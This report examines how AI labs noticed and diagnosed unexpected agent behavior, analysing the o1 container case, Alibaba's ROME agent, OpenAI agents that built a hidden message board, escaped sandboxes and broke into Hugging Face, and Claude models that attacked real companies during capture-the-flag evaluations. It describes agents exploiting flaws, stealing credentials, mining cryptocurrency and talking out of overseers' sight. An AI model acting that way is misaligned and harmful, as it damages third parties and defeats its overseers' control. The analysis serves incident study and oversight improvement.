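# Unexpected AI agent behavior inside labs explained as bugs or misconfiguration

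## How unexpected agent behavior is noticed, diagnosed and closed in an AI lab

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools such as a command line or a web browser to act over many steps. The companies that build agents train and test them in very large numbers, mostly without a person watching each run. In some runs, agents have done things that nobody approved, such as getting around network limits. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic has also reported intrusions from its own tests. Developers have often explained such events first, or mainly, as a software bug, a misconfigured test or an operational error.

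A bug or misconfiguration sometimes fully explains an agent's unexpected behavior. The explanation can also be true but incomplete. For example, repairing a broken test doesn't address what the agent chose to do when it found the test broken. This section defines some terms and describes how a lab handles unexpected behavior, to show how the agent's choice gets overlooked.

### Terms

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* uses "agentic" to describe a system that acts on its own, using tools and taking several actions in sequence.

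## How unexpected agent behavior is noticed, diagnosed and closed in an AI lab

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools such as a command line or a web browser to act over many steps. The companies that build agents train and test them in very large numbers, mostly without a person watching each run. In some of those runs, agents have done things that nobody approved, such as getting around network limits. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic has also reported intrusions from its own tests. Developers have often explained such events first, or mainly, as a software bug, a misconfigured test or an operational error.

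A bug or misconfiguration sometimes fully explains an agent's unexpected behavior. The explanation can also be true but incomplete, because repairing a broken test doesn't address what the agent chose to do when it encountered the test. Understanding how that choice gets overlooked requires some terminology and an outline of how a lab handles unexpected events.

### Terms

A model acts through a harness, or scaffolding, which is the software that gives it tools, instructions and memory and runs its actions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and the model together, so a bad result may come from either. The agent usually works inside a sandbox, a computing environment that should keep its actions from reaching other systems. Many sandboxes consist of containers, isolated packages of software that share one machine.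 An environment fault is a bug or misconfiguration in the harness or sandbox, or a task that is impossible to complete. Model conduct is what the agent chose to do in the environment it was given, including whether it crossed limits it knew about.

Most of the runs relevant here come from reinforcement learning and capability evaluations. In a reinforcement learning run, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, and developers may switch off some safeguards for it so that the result shows the model's full ability. Both can lead to reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

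Misalignment is a model's tendency to act against what its developers or users intend. People also apply the word to single actions. For example, in its summary of the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI called the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". One such action is evidence of a tendency, but the strength of that evidence depends on the circumstances.

The main evidence of how an agent behaved is the transcript of its run, which contains its messages, its tool calls and, if the lab keeps it, its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before or between actions). AI control monitoring means watching an agent's actions and reasoning on the assumption that the agent may be misaligned, while ordinary system monitoring looks for crashes, overloads and human intruders.

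### Why staff start with the routine reading

Large computing systems fail often. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a cluster of 504 GPUs (the processors that train AI models), treats failures as an expected property of large-scale training. It cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of pre-training for Llama 3 405B, or about one every three hours. Interruptions are more frequent on bigger clusters, and *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) puts the interval at 18 minutes for a job on 100,000 GPUs. It also reports that hardware caused 78% of the interruptions in a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs and software bugs caused 7.1%, while 1.0% remained unexplained. *L4* (2025), which examined 428 failed training jobs, also found that hardware faults were the most common cause, followed by users' errors in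 code and configuration.

In one odd case at Meta, 32 adjacent parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values, and engineers traced the jump to a single faulty machine. Someone who saw only the symptom might well have looked for a cause in the model.

However, Meta's figures come from pre-training, when a model learns to predict text and takes no actions through tools, so a model could hardly have appeared among the causes. The figures show what infrastructure staff have learned to expect but provide little direct evidence about agents.

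Tests of agents give more direct evidence that technical faults can cause failures. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a test in which as many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects published findings in which errors in using tools accounted for more than 50% of failed tasks on some benchmarks. Training environments have similar problems. OpenAI wrote in its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident that unstable infrastructure and subtle misconfigurations, at the scale of its training runs, make it hard to ensure that every problem has an intended solution. Anthropic's engineers offer the rule of thumb that when a frontier model fails a task on every one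 of many attempts, the task is most likely broken.

Staff are right to start with the routine explanation, a bug or misconfiguration. Stopping there is harder to justify, because the purpose of a safety review is to find rare events, and a fault that is the likely cause of a thousand alerts may still not be the cause of the one that matters. Kirgis and colleagues observe that a small number of confirmed incidents may be enough for such a review, and that reviewers should therefore design the search to miss as little as possible.

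### From signal to disclosure

The full process for handling an anomaly has six steps, though labs divide the work differently and many small faults never reach the last step. The table combines practices that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have described.

| Step | Who usually handles it | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | An automated monitor, or an employee who notices something | Is this out of the ordinary? |
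| Triage | On-call infrastructure or security staff | What is it, how serious is it, and who should take it? |
| Diagnosis | Infrastructure, security, research or alignment staff, depending on triage | What caused it? |
| Repair | The team that owns the faulty part | What must change before work resumes? |
| Closure | Whoever leads the response | Do we know enough to stop looking? |
| Disclosure | Leadership, with legal, security and research staff | Who outside the lab should know? |

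Escalation means passing an alert to people with the authority to investigate further or stop the activity, and it can happen at any point.

The diagnosis depends largely on who makes it, because each profession asks different questions. Infrastructure staff ask what broke and how soon the job can restart. Security staff ask who gained access to what. Research staff ask whether the score still measures the ability they meant to test. Alignment staff, who study whether models act as intended, ask what the agent was trying to do and whether it knew about any limit it crossed. Only the alignment staff's questions are mainly about the agent's conduct, and they usually get to ask them only if somebody sends them the case.

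Anthropic's container errors are an example of this process working well on an ordinary fault. Anthropic noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, differed from the public leaderboard and that the error rate was high. It traced the problem to a memory setting that made the system kill any container that exceeded its recommended allowance, even for an instant. To check, Anthropic ran the same model with the same harness and tasks under six resource settings. The infrastructure error rate fell from 5.8% under the strictest setting to 2.1% with three times the allowance, and to 0.5% with no cap. Anthropic recommended a looser ceiling and published the results.

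The agent's choices mattered a little even here. On one task, some models installed a large set of software packages and ran out of memory before writing any code, while others used the standard library and stayed within the limit. The difference was no cause for concern, but it shows that "the container ran out of memory" and "the agent did something that used up the memory" can describe the same crash.

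The tools that staff use for diagnosis shape the answers they get. Meta's engineers built a program that traces a stalled training job to the machine responsible, and its only possible output is a server or a short list of servers. When they deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, it identified the right server 97.8% of the time, according to Salpekar and colleagues.

Judging an agent's conduct requires reading more of the transcript than its last line. An agent may pass a test through real skill or by copying the answer from a file's history, and it may fail because a tool was missing. Kirgis and colleagues add that classifying a run as reward hacking requires the full set of instructions and constraints the agent received, as well as its actions. Assembling that set takes work because the test, the harness and the model's provider may each contribute part of it.

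People who read transcripts often look for faults in the test. *SentinelBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that monitor websites over long periods, reports a search of its logs for cases where a faulty task or test environment, and not the agent, had caused the failure. This is sensible quality control for a benchmark, but it would be a risky way to sort incidents because a single run can involve both causes. A first reading can also miss problems. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that one agent's official harness was found to contain test examples only after the evaluations of that agent were finished.

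Some signals are identified as agent behavior from the start. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in 2026 on a system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal coding agents. According to OpenAI, the system covered tens of millions of runs in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing it. None reached the highest severity level. The alerts went to members of the company's safety oversight and security incident response teams, so no infrastructure engineer first had to recognize that a model was involved. An outage or a burst of strange network traffic is less certain to reach the right teams. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI concluded that agents' behavior does not always fit the traditional categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognizing it can take several specialist teams.

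### Three meanings of "written off as a bug"

Critics who say a lab wrote off an incident as a bug may be making any of three different charges.

They may mean that nobody realized a model was the cause. In that case, staff restored a service or blocked traffic, blamed a machine fault or a human intruder, and never opened a transcript. We can call this an unseen cause. The mistake happens at triage or diagnosis and need not involve bad judgment about AI, since the people on call may have had no evidence pointing to a model.

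Or they may mean that staff knew a model was responsible and judged the activity harmless. That judgment can be correct. In a flight-booking test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the test as written, but Anthropic considered its solution better for the user. The judgment is doubtful when it rests only on how the run ended, because an agent may have tried to bypass an access control and given up without causing damage.

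In the remaining case, the lab acknowledges the agent's conduct but applies an environment label, classing the incident as an environment fault. Everyone may agree on what happened, and the dispute is over what to do next. A faulty environment needs a patch, but a finding about conduct also requires someone to examine the model and its training. The label may be fair if the fault was real and the agent did nothing its instructions ruled out.

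An incident can receive more than one of these descriptions between the first alert and the public account. Outsiders can check an environment label most easily, because the lab publishes it. An unseen cause is much harder for them to find, and they usually learn of it only if the lab reviews its old alerts and reports what its staff missed.

### The o1 container case

The *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), published on September 12, 2024, describes an early example. A system card reports the tests a developer ran on a model. OpenAI tested a version of o1-preview that lacked the additional safety training it gives to models it intends to launch. The model's task was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. This challenge required exploiting a flaw in software running in a separate container.

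That container failed to start because of a bug in the evaluation infrastructure, so the challenge could not be solved as designed. Unable to connect, the model scanned the test network. It did not find the target, but it found the control interface for Docker, the program that managed the containers, running on the evaluation's host machine. A misconfiguration had left the interface open. The model used it to locate the broken container and briefly tried to work out why it would not start. When that failed, it launched a new copy of the container with an altered start command that printed the flag, and read the flag from the logs.

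OpenAI reported both environment faults, the failed start and the open interface, as well as the model's behavior, which it described under a heading about reward hacking. It called the behavior "benign" and within the range of system administration and troubleshooting that it expects of models, but added in the same sentence that the example reflects "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and access. OpenAI explained that when the model's goal proved impossible, the model gathered more resources, in this case access to the host, and used them to reach the goal in an unexpected way.

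OpenAI traced every step to the model, so the cause plainly did not go unseen. It also classified the episode as a kind of model behavior, not an environment problem. The description "dismissed as harmless" fits better, but only loosely, because OpenAI published the conduct and explained why it might matter.

The word "benign" seems well supported as a description of the outcome, but less so as a description of the model. OpenAI stated that its infrastructure did not depend on the container or virtual-machine boundary for security and had remained secure. That reflects the lab's precautions and does not show that the model would have respected a boundary that mattered. In the model's favor, it tried to repair the target before going around it, and hacking challenges reward ingenuity. Most of the solutions that o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini found were shortcuts the contest organizers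 had not foreseen. OpenAI's written account omits whether the instructions limited where the model could look, which a reader would need to know to judge its conduct.

In the same card, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, recommended basic monitoring of chains of thought for scheming, meaning attempts to game oversight. The recommendation applied to models working as agents in high-stakes settings such as automated AI research.

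In its December 2024 system card for the full o1 model, OpenAI reported that it had not observed the reward hacking it had seen from o1-preview on its cybersecurity tasks. It also mentioned an updated evaluation methodology. The difference could be due to a change in the model or to a test environment that no longer allowed the same exploit.

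## Alerts first read as infrastructure trouble at Alibaba and OpenAI

Staff at Alibaba, and several times at OpenAI in 2026, discovered an agent's behavior through a network alert or a failed server. Such signals don't necessarily point to a model. Alibaba's team first suspected other causes before tracing the problem to the agent. OpenAI's responders identified the agents two weeks before the Hugging Face breach and let the evaluation continue.

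### Firewall alerts at Alibaba

ROME is an open-source agent for programming and other tasks that use tools. Its developers, a joint team that trained it on Alibaba's cloud, described the project in *Let It Flow* (2025). For the reinforcement learning part of the training, the team built a system that ran each task in its own sandbox with limited network access.

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of security-policy violations from the training servers, and the team met urgently. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to probe or enter the internal network, and some matched the patterns of cryptocurrency mining. The team treated the alerts as a conventional security incident and suspected either misconfigured egress controls (the rules on outbound traffic) or an outside intruder. Both guesses were sensible, because misconfigured network rules are common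 and people who break into cloud servers often use them to mine cryptocurrency.

But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with system telemetry and records of the reinforcement learning runs. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was calling tools and executing code. The team found in the model's logs for those episodes that the agent had started the tool calls that led to the traffic.

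That last step provides most of the evidence. Training servers run an agent's code for much of the day, so some alerts would overlap with episodes by chance, and even a perfect overlap could mean that an intruder was busy on the same machines. A logged command that opens the connection leaves far less doubt. The team could find it only because it had kept timestamped records of both the network and the training runs, and somebody thought to compare them.

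In the most striking instance, the agent had opened a remote-access connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, which can bypass defenses that screen only incoming traffic. It had also used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. The prompts hadn't asked for these actions, and the tasks didn't require them.

It seems well established that the agent's own commands caused the traffic, but it is much less clear why the agent issued them. The team called the events "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, which suggests that the agent had come to treat outside access and computing power as useful means. The account includes no quotes from the agent's reasoning and no count of the episodes. It also leaves open whether the agent might have picked up the idea from text or code it was working on.

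The first diagnosis had some merit. An outbound connection that reached an outside address must have got past whatever controls existed, so the egress rules probably had a gap. If the team had only tightened the rules, it would have fixed a real fault but never learned what was using the gap. Instead, it gathered the logs for the entire dataset, searched them for similar behavior, and sorted what it found into problems of security, controllability and trustworthiness.

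### Notes on a package server

OpenAI's sandboxes often had no direct internet access, but the agents inside them needed to install software. OpenAI therefore ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package server, to supply the packages. Many of the sandboxes logged in to it with the same credential, so an agent in one run could leave a file where an agent in another run would find it.

In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI reconstructed what agents did with that server between April and July. The table shows the agents' actions alongside what OpenAI's staff saw at the time, because a timeline compiled afterwards can make events look more obvious than they were.

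| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff saw, and how they read it | What staff did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 20 | Wrote the first known file to the package server | No observation on record | Nothing |
| May 12 | Left the first message for other agents | No observation on record | Nothing |
| About May 26 | Reached the internet through a flaw in the server | An internal team saw message-board activity and disallowed internet access; its reading is not public | No response on record |
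| June 27 | Scanned the research network | Responders traced an alert to a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found an administrator-level compromise | Took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| July 6–7 | Tried to reach the internet again, at first without success | No observation on record | Rebuilt the server and resumed evaluations |
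| July 8 | Reached the internet and opened a new message channel | No alert on record | Nothing |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | No alert on record | Nothing |
| July 19–20 | Took control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure | Responders tied an alert to the evaluation, and a day later to Hugging Face | Stopped the evaluation and told Hugging Face |

The April 20 file appears only in the timeline at the end of OpenAI's report. The narrative begins on May 8, when an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on linked Google Drive documents. The agent could not open the links, which made the task impossible, though OpenAI had not intended this. After reasoning at length, the agent tried to reach the internet through the package server. The attempt failed and left a file behind.

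Four days later another agent was missing a protein database file. It inferred that an agent elsewhere might have a copy and wrote a note to the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" On May 13 other agents began finding such notes and adding their own. OpenAI later called the collection a message board. The agents built it using only the credential they already had, so a tool that monitored for break-ins had little to detect.

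By May 26 they had gone further and exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet, partly using information from the board. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and found instances of internet access that the rules did not allow. OpenAI has not said which team this was, what it concluded, or whether it told anyone, so it is unclear whether someone closed a report during triage or the team never made one. This was the clearest of the early signals because the team had seen agents cross a limit and did not have to infer it from a server fault.

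On the same day, agents in a separate research workload found six Hugging Face user credentials that their owners had exposed on the internet. The agents used these credentials to create a Hugging Face repository and host a small relay program there. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity led to the July intrusion. Even so, a review of all disallowed internet use in late May could have found agents using other people's logins on an outside company's platform.

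The public learned of the board on August 5, when OpenAI staff gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference. According to Fortune (2026), they said agents had been leaving one another files of notes since May, which made each agent's discoveries available to the rest.

### The decision of June 27

OpenAI dates the first confirmed two-way exchange between agents on the board to June 17. It took place on a second copy of the server. On June 26 the agents began sharing methods for reaching the internet. That evening, agents in ExploitGym, an evaluation in which models are asked to develop working attacks on vulnerable software, used a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator rights over the package server. They then created two administrator accounts.

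On June 27, a cybersecurity monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program checks many network ports to learn which services respond. Attackers commonly do this to survey a network. Responders linked the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using the package server as an improvised message board and as a network pivot, a machine from which to reach others. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

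OpenAI's responders correctly identified its agents as the cause, so critics are wrong to say that OpenAI mistook them for a software fault in this episode. By OpenAI's account, the responders also found the board. In the terms used earlier, the episode comes closest to a judgment that known model conduct was harmless, rather than an unseen cause. OpenAI has not published the responders' reasons, and has said only that they saw no need to stop.

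The responders could reasonably have thought that the sandbox was working when they saw scanning inside a research network. ExploitGym tells agents to attack software, so a port sweep during a run can look like the test working as planned. OpenAI does not suggest that the responders knew about the internet access in May, or that they had found the administrator accounts created the previous evening.

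Yet the license covered only the assigned targets. The package server was shared equipment that OpenAI had provided for installing software, and the agents using the board belonged to separate runs that were not supposed to communicate. A network pivot is by definition a move outside the area where one is meant to stay. The phrase "network pivot" comes from OpenAI's August report, and the responders may have used milder language in June. Those facts warranted an opinion from someone who studies model behavior, but OpenAI's account does not mention anyone asking for one.

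The failure to share the finding was worse than the decision itself. On-call staff often have to judge quickly, and a mistaken judgment does limited damage if other people hear of it. The responders had found the message board, but OpenAI wrote that on July 5 and 6, more than a week later, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response still didn't know about it or understand why communication among agents mattered. An internal team had also seen the board in May, so at least two groups inside OpenAI knew about it, but the information hadn't reached the people who needed it.

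Stopping the run in response to the alert could have interrupted the agents before the breach. They first executed their own scripts on the package server on June 29, two days after the alert, which gave them lasting control of it. But the board was on a server that many workloads shared, and halting one evaluation would not have removed it or changed what the agents had already learned in training. A stop would probably have helped more indirectly, by making someone decide what had to be true before the evaluation could restart. That person would have had a reason to ask about the board, and perhaps about the internet access in May.

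### The outage and the rebuild

OpenAI's monitoring raised the next alert on July 5, after heavy traffic from the agents had made the package server unavailable late on July 4. Responders first treated the problem as an ordinary outage, but while restoring the service they noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident. They found an unauthorized user account, unauthorized repositories, altered settings and add-on scripts that could run commands, all of which pointed to an administrator-level compromise.

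OpenAI's actions were prompt and competent as a response to a break-in. It took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server came online at 01:16 UTC on July 6, less than six hours after the discovery time in OpenAI's timeline. Staff removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted agents' requests. They reported the flaw to JFrog the same day. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7.

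Every item on that list concerns the server. The responders evidently connected the agents with the compromise, since they revoked the agents' credentials. But OpenAI mentions no change at this stage to the models, the tasks or the instructions, and no review of the transcripts. In practice, the staff treated the incident as a problem with the environment. They closed the hole in the server, and the same evaluations could continue. The same models then resumed work alongside a server they had already learned to misuse.

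The repair held for just under 47 hours. OpenAI's timeline records three failed attempts on July 6 to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server. An infrastructure engineer could have taken those errors as proof that the fix worked, but someone studying the agents' behavior would have seen that they were still trying. OpenAI does not indicate that anyone looked at the errors at the time. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, an agent reached the public internet. By that afternoon, agents had found another way to leave messages on the server and were using a new board. Some of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained during the weeks when the old board existed.

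On July 9 two agents independently gained full control inside the virtual machine that housed their sandbox. The second then tried to reach the internet and got past OpenAI's outbound network controls by exploiting the package server. On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. From July 11 to July 13 agents used such credentials, together with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, to run commands on 41 of its production servers and copy four private code repositories. They went from one machine to administrator access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

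OpenAI records no alert from those days. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concluded from the technical report that the monitoring never warned the researchers running the evaluation. OpenAI had focused its chain-of-thought monitoring on its internal coding agents and gave much less attention to research workloads like these.

### Two investigations of one intrusion

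Investigators at Hugging Face, the target of the attack, traced activity back to 02:28 UTC on July 9, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. That first day's activity may be why some press accounts date the breach to July 9, though it took place on an outside service that the agents used as a launching point. The investigators dated the entry into Hugging Face's production systems to July 11 and the cutoff of access to July 13. The daily totals in their report add up to 17,613 actions. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, it described thousands of actions across "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes", The Stack reported.

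Hugging Face knew in some detail what an intruder had done, but not who the intruder was. OpenAI had the transcripts and its package server's logs. Parts of OpenAI also knew that its agents had talked to one another and reached the internet, but the company did not know that there was a victim. On July 17, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

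That message would have been understandable from an employee who knew only of the July 5 incident. They would have remembered a flaw in a package server, since repaired, and had no particular reason to think of Hugging Face. They might well have read a description of swarming sandboxes differently if they had also known about the boards, the disallowed internet access and the use of Hugging Face accounts in May. OpenAI's account does not suggest that anyone knew all of this on July 17.

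The alert that exposed the problem did not appear to involve Hugging Face. At 12:03 UTC on Sunday, July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related requests from accounts belonging to the package server. Responders tied the alert to ExploitGym and began to stop the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents gained control of a machine underneath their environment and read 956 stored secrets, including sensor credentials for the monitoring tool. The alerts of June 27 and July 5 had also come on weekends. OpenAI does not say whether staffing slowed any of the three responses.

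In the first hours of July 20, responders shut down workloads that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that had carried messages. They also examined a storage account on another company's platform, where agents had kept files, and saved its contents before removing them. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again, this time so that Hugging Face could replace them.

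Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its own intrusion, so OpenAI's agents had collected secrets that Hugging Face's attacker had also taken. Hugging Face then said its evidence included the address of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. The two credentials alone could have matched by coincidence, because someone else might have found the same secrets, but the further matches made that very hard to believe. OpenAI told Hugging Face that its models were likely involved and disclosed this publicly on July 21.

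The match depended on record-keeping at both companies. Hugging Face had recorded which credentials it had replaced and why. OpenAI's responders had copied the outside account before clearing it, though they could have just deleted everything in it as a containment measure.

OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines did not fully agree, even after the companies pooled their evidence. On Dubach's reading of the Hugging Face report, the agents ran their first recovered root-level command (one with full control of the machine) on an outside sandbox at 04:01 UTC on July 9. OpenAI's timeline puts the first confirmed root access on an outside service at 11:34 that day. The entries may refer to different commands or machines, or each company's logs may have had gaps that the other's partly filled.

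Press reports give a slightly different version of the discovery. According to Security Affairs' summary of a July Reuters investigation, which drew on unnamed sources, OpenAI staff found the evidence in internal logs over the weekend of July 18 and 19. In the copy CTech published, two of the sources said staff found it only after Hugging Face's blog post. Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* dates the companies' first contact to July 20. Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face* notes that OpenAI told Reuters its story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them.

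OpenAI's later report confirms the weekend and adds the customer inquiry of July 17, which the press had apparently not heard about. It also credits an internal alert with starting the investigation, while Reuters' sources put more weight on the blog post. The two accounts are compatible, since the alert led OpenAI to the files and the intrusion Hugging Face had already disclosed explained what they meant.

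### What OpenAI conceded, and what staff had reportedly warned

In its August report, OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", but it did not specify which. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) pointed to the team's observation in May and the June 27 alert, which are the likely candidates. The July 5 compromise also belongs with them, because the response to it was confined to the server. OpenAI added that it was still reviewing how it handles alignment incidents in training and testing.

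The phrase about hindsight is fair to the person on call in June, who could not have foreseen an attack on Hugging Face. It is a less fair description of the information staff already had. Agents that were not supposed to have internet access had used it in May, and agents that were not supposed to communicate were doing so in June. Staff could have seen that these were breaches of OpenAI's own rules without knowing what would happen in July.

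The public depends heavily on OpenAI's own account of events before July 7, including the June 27 decision. CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI's lawyers hired, helped validate key findings. The research organizations METR and Redwood independently examined the agents' behavior, but only from July 7 to July 13, Forlini reported.

Journalists have also reported earlier warnings from inside OpenAI, though the evidence for them varies. The best documented is in a New York Times investigation of September 2026, which DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Months before the breach, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The newspaper saw messages in which they raised this concern. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly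 as possible to keep the releases on time. The workers, who spoke anonymously, said that no new security measures followed.

An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, but acknowledged a need to move faster. (The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses.) The emails seem to have concerned monitoring in general. Nothing in the article suggests that the two employees knew about the message board, so their warning should not count as a third sighting of it. The warning does make it harder to argue that nobody at OpenAI had thought of the weakness.

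The Financial Times spoke to more than half a dozen people with knowledge of the matter, some of whom said OpenAI had been warned more specifically that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. According to OODA Loop's summary, the warning followed tests in which models had shown they could escape their environments and attempt real-world damage. That is close to what happened, but the summary does not identify who gave the warning or who received it.

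Three people may have been describing the board when they told Reuters that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, with instructions for getting free of OpenAI's internal constraints. One person said monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. Reuters could not establish whether the notes or the disconnected monitoring were linked to the July attack, according to Aaj News' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say*. The notes resemble the messages OpenAI described in August, though OpenAI wrote of agents addressing other agents and did not confirm the Reuters account. Nothing in OpenAI's report clearly corresponds to the disconnected monitors.

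OpenAI's engineers knew of the general danger. On July 1, four days after the on-call staff let the evaluation continue, Abhishek Bhardwaj of OpenAI gave a public talk on the design of agent sandboxes. He warned that a model might try to take full control of a system because it was too eager to help, and he argued for virtual machines that would make escape much harder. The Stack, which reported the talk after the breach, observed that the sandbox design had not failed. The escape went through the package server, which OpenAI had deliberately connected to the sandboxes.

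The same article quoted Jason Keirstead, the technology chief of the security company LangGuard AI, as saying there had apparently been "no monitoring of this environment at all" beyond a recording of the models' output. He was partly wrong, since OpenAI's August report shows that monitoring tools raised alerts on June 27 and July 5, and both times the responders found agents where they should not have been. His complaint is much more accurate for the following week, when agents spent three days inside Hugging Face and no alert reached the people running the test.

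## Intrusions explained as misconfigured tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure of July 21, 2026 prompted Anthropic to review the records of its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic started on July 23 and by the next day had found three intrusions into real organizations, the earliest from April. On July 30 it described them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and attributed them mainly to a misconfigured test. A week later, Meta gave a similar explanation for a case of its own. Both companies had used the security firm Irregular as a contractor.

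Anthropic revised its explanation within six weeks and published much of the evidence behind the change, so outsiders can check its first account more closely than Meta's or Google's.

### Six runs out of 141,006

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model reached the internet and broke into a real organization's systems. Four of those runs hit the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents. It halted its cyber evaluations on the day the review began, and on July 27 it notified Irregular and contacted the three organizations. The two it reached had not detected the intrusions.

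All six runs were capture-the-flag challenges in environments Irregular had built. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but it set no limits on where they could look for the flag. The machines had a live internet connection because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with its contractor. The models had received their usual safety training but ran without the misuse filters that Anthropic puts on its released products.

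Six in 141,006 is not a good measure of how often Claude misbehaves, because a model that can finish its task as designed has little reason to stray from it. The rate could be far higher among runs in which the model was both stuck and online, but Anthropic's post doesn't give the number of those runs.

### What each model did

For one test, Irregular invented a target company whose name turned out to be nearly the same as a real company's. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 made no progress against the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognized in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it didn't stop for that reason in any of them. In two, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

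Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on September 9, 2026, adds details from the most aggressive of the four runs. The model spent about 1,800 actions on the intended target before it found the real one. It then downloaded users' email addresses, deleted a user's account and read chat histories. The attack ended when the company's server stopped responding.

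Claude Mythos 5 attacked more indirectly. It found instructions in the fictional company's files for new developers to install a Python package that nobody had registered on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The model planned to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the company to install it. Registering on PyPI required an email address, and most email providers required a phone number. The model tried payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number, then found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. The package stayed online for less than an hour and ran on 15 real machines, all of which Anthropic believes belonged to security vendors that scan new packages. One vendor's scanner leaked credentials, and the model used them to enter the vendor's live database.

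Early in that run, Mythos 5 wrote that the bot protection on PyPI "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step it noted that uploading the package to the real registry would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the environment was staged, because it did not recognize the certificate authorities that secured its connections and the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. The certificate authorities were genuine and the year was correct. When the vendors' scanners began installing the package, it took them for scripted actors. The session timed out while it was preparing another malicious package.

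The third was an unreleased model that Anthropic uses for research. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, and while looking for it, the model ended up on the internet. It used about 50,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) of reasoning to test whether that internet was real, and decided that it was in a sealed replica. It scanned roughly 9,000 addresses, assumed that nearby machines were targets for other contestants, and broke into one company's application. Later it recognized the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped.

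### The case for an operational failure

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", though it granted that no sharp line separates the two. It reasoned that a capture-the-flag task is an instruction to attack another system, so the models were doing what Anthropic had asked. Anthropic had also told them, wrongly, that they could not reach the internet. Designers of such tests often make simulated targets look realistic, so a target's realistic appearance doesn't prove that it is real. The models therefore believed, "arguably reasonably", that they were attacking simulations. The internet connection was open, so they had not forced their way out, and Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The newest of the three models had stopped once it realized that its target was real.

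Much of this is sound. A human contestant whose employer had assured them that the network was sealed would also discount much odd evidence. The contrast with OpenAI's agents is also fair, because those agents had exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out.

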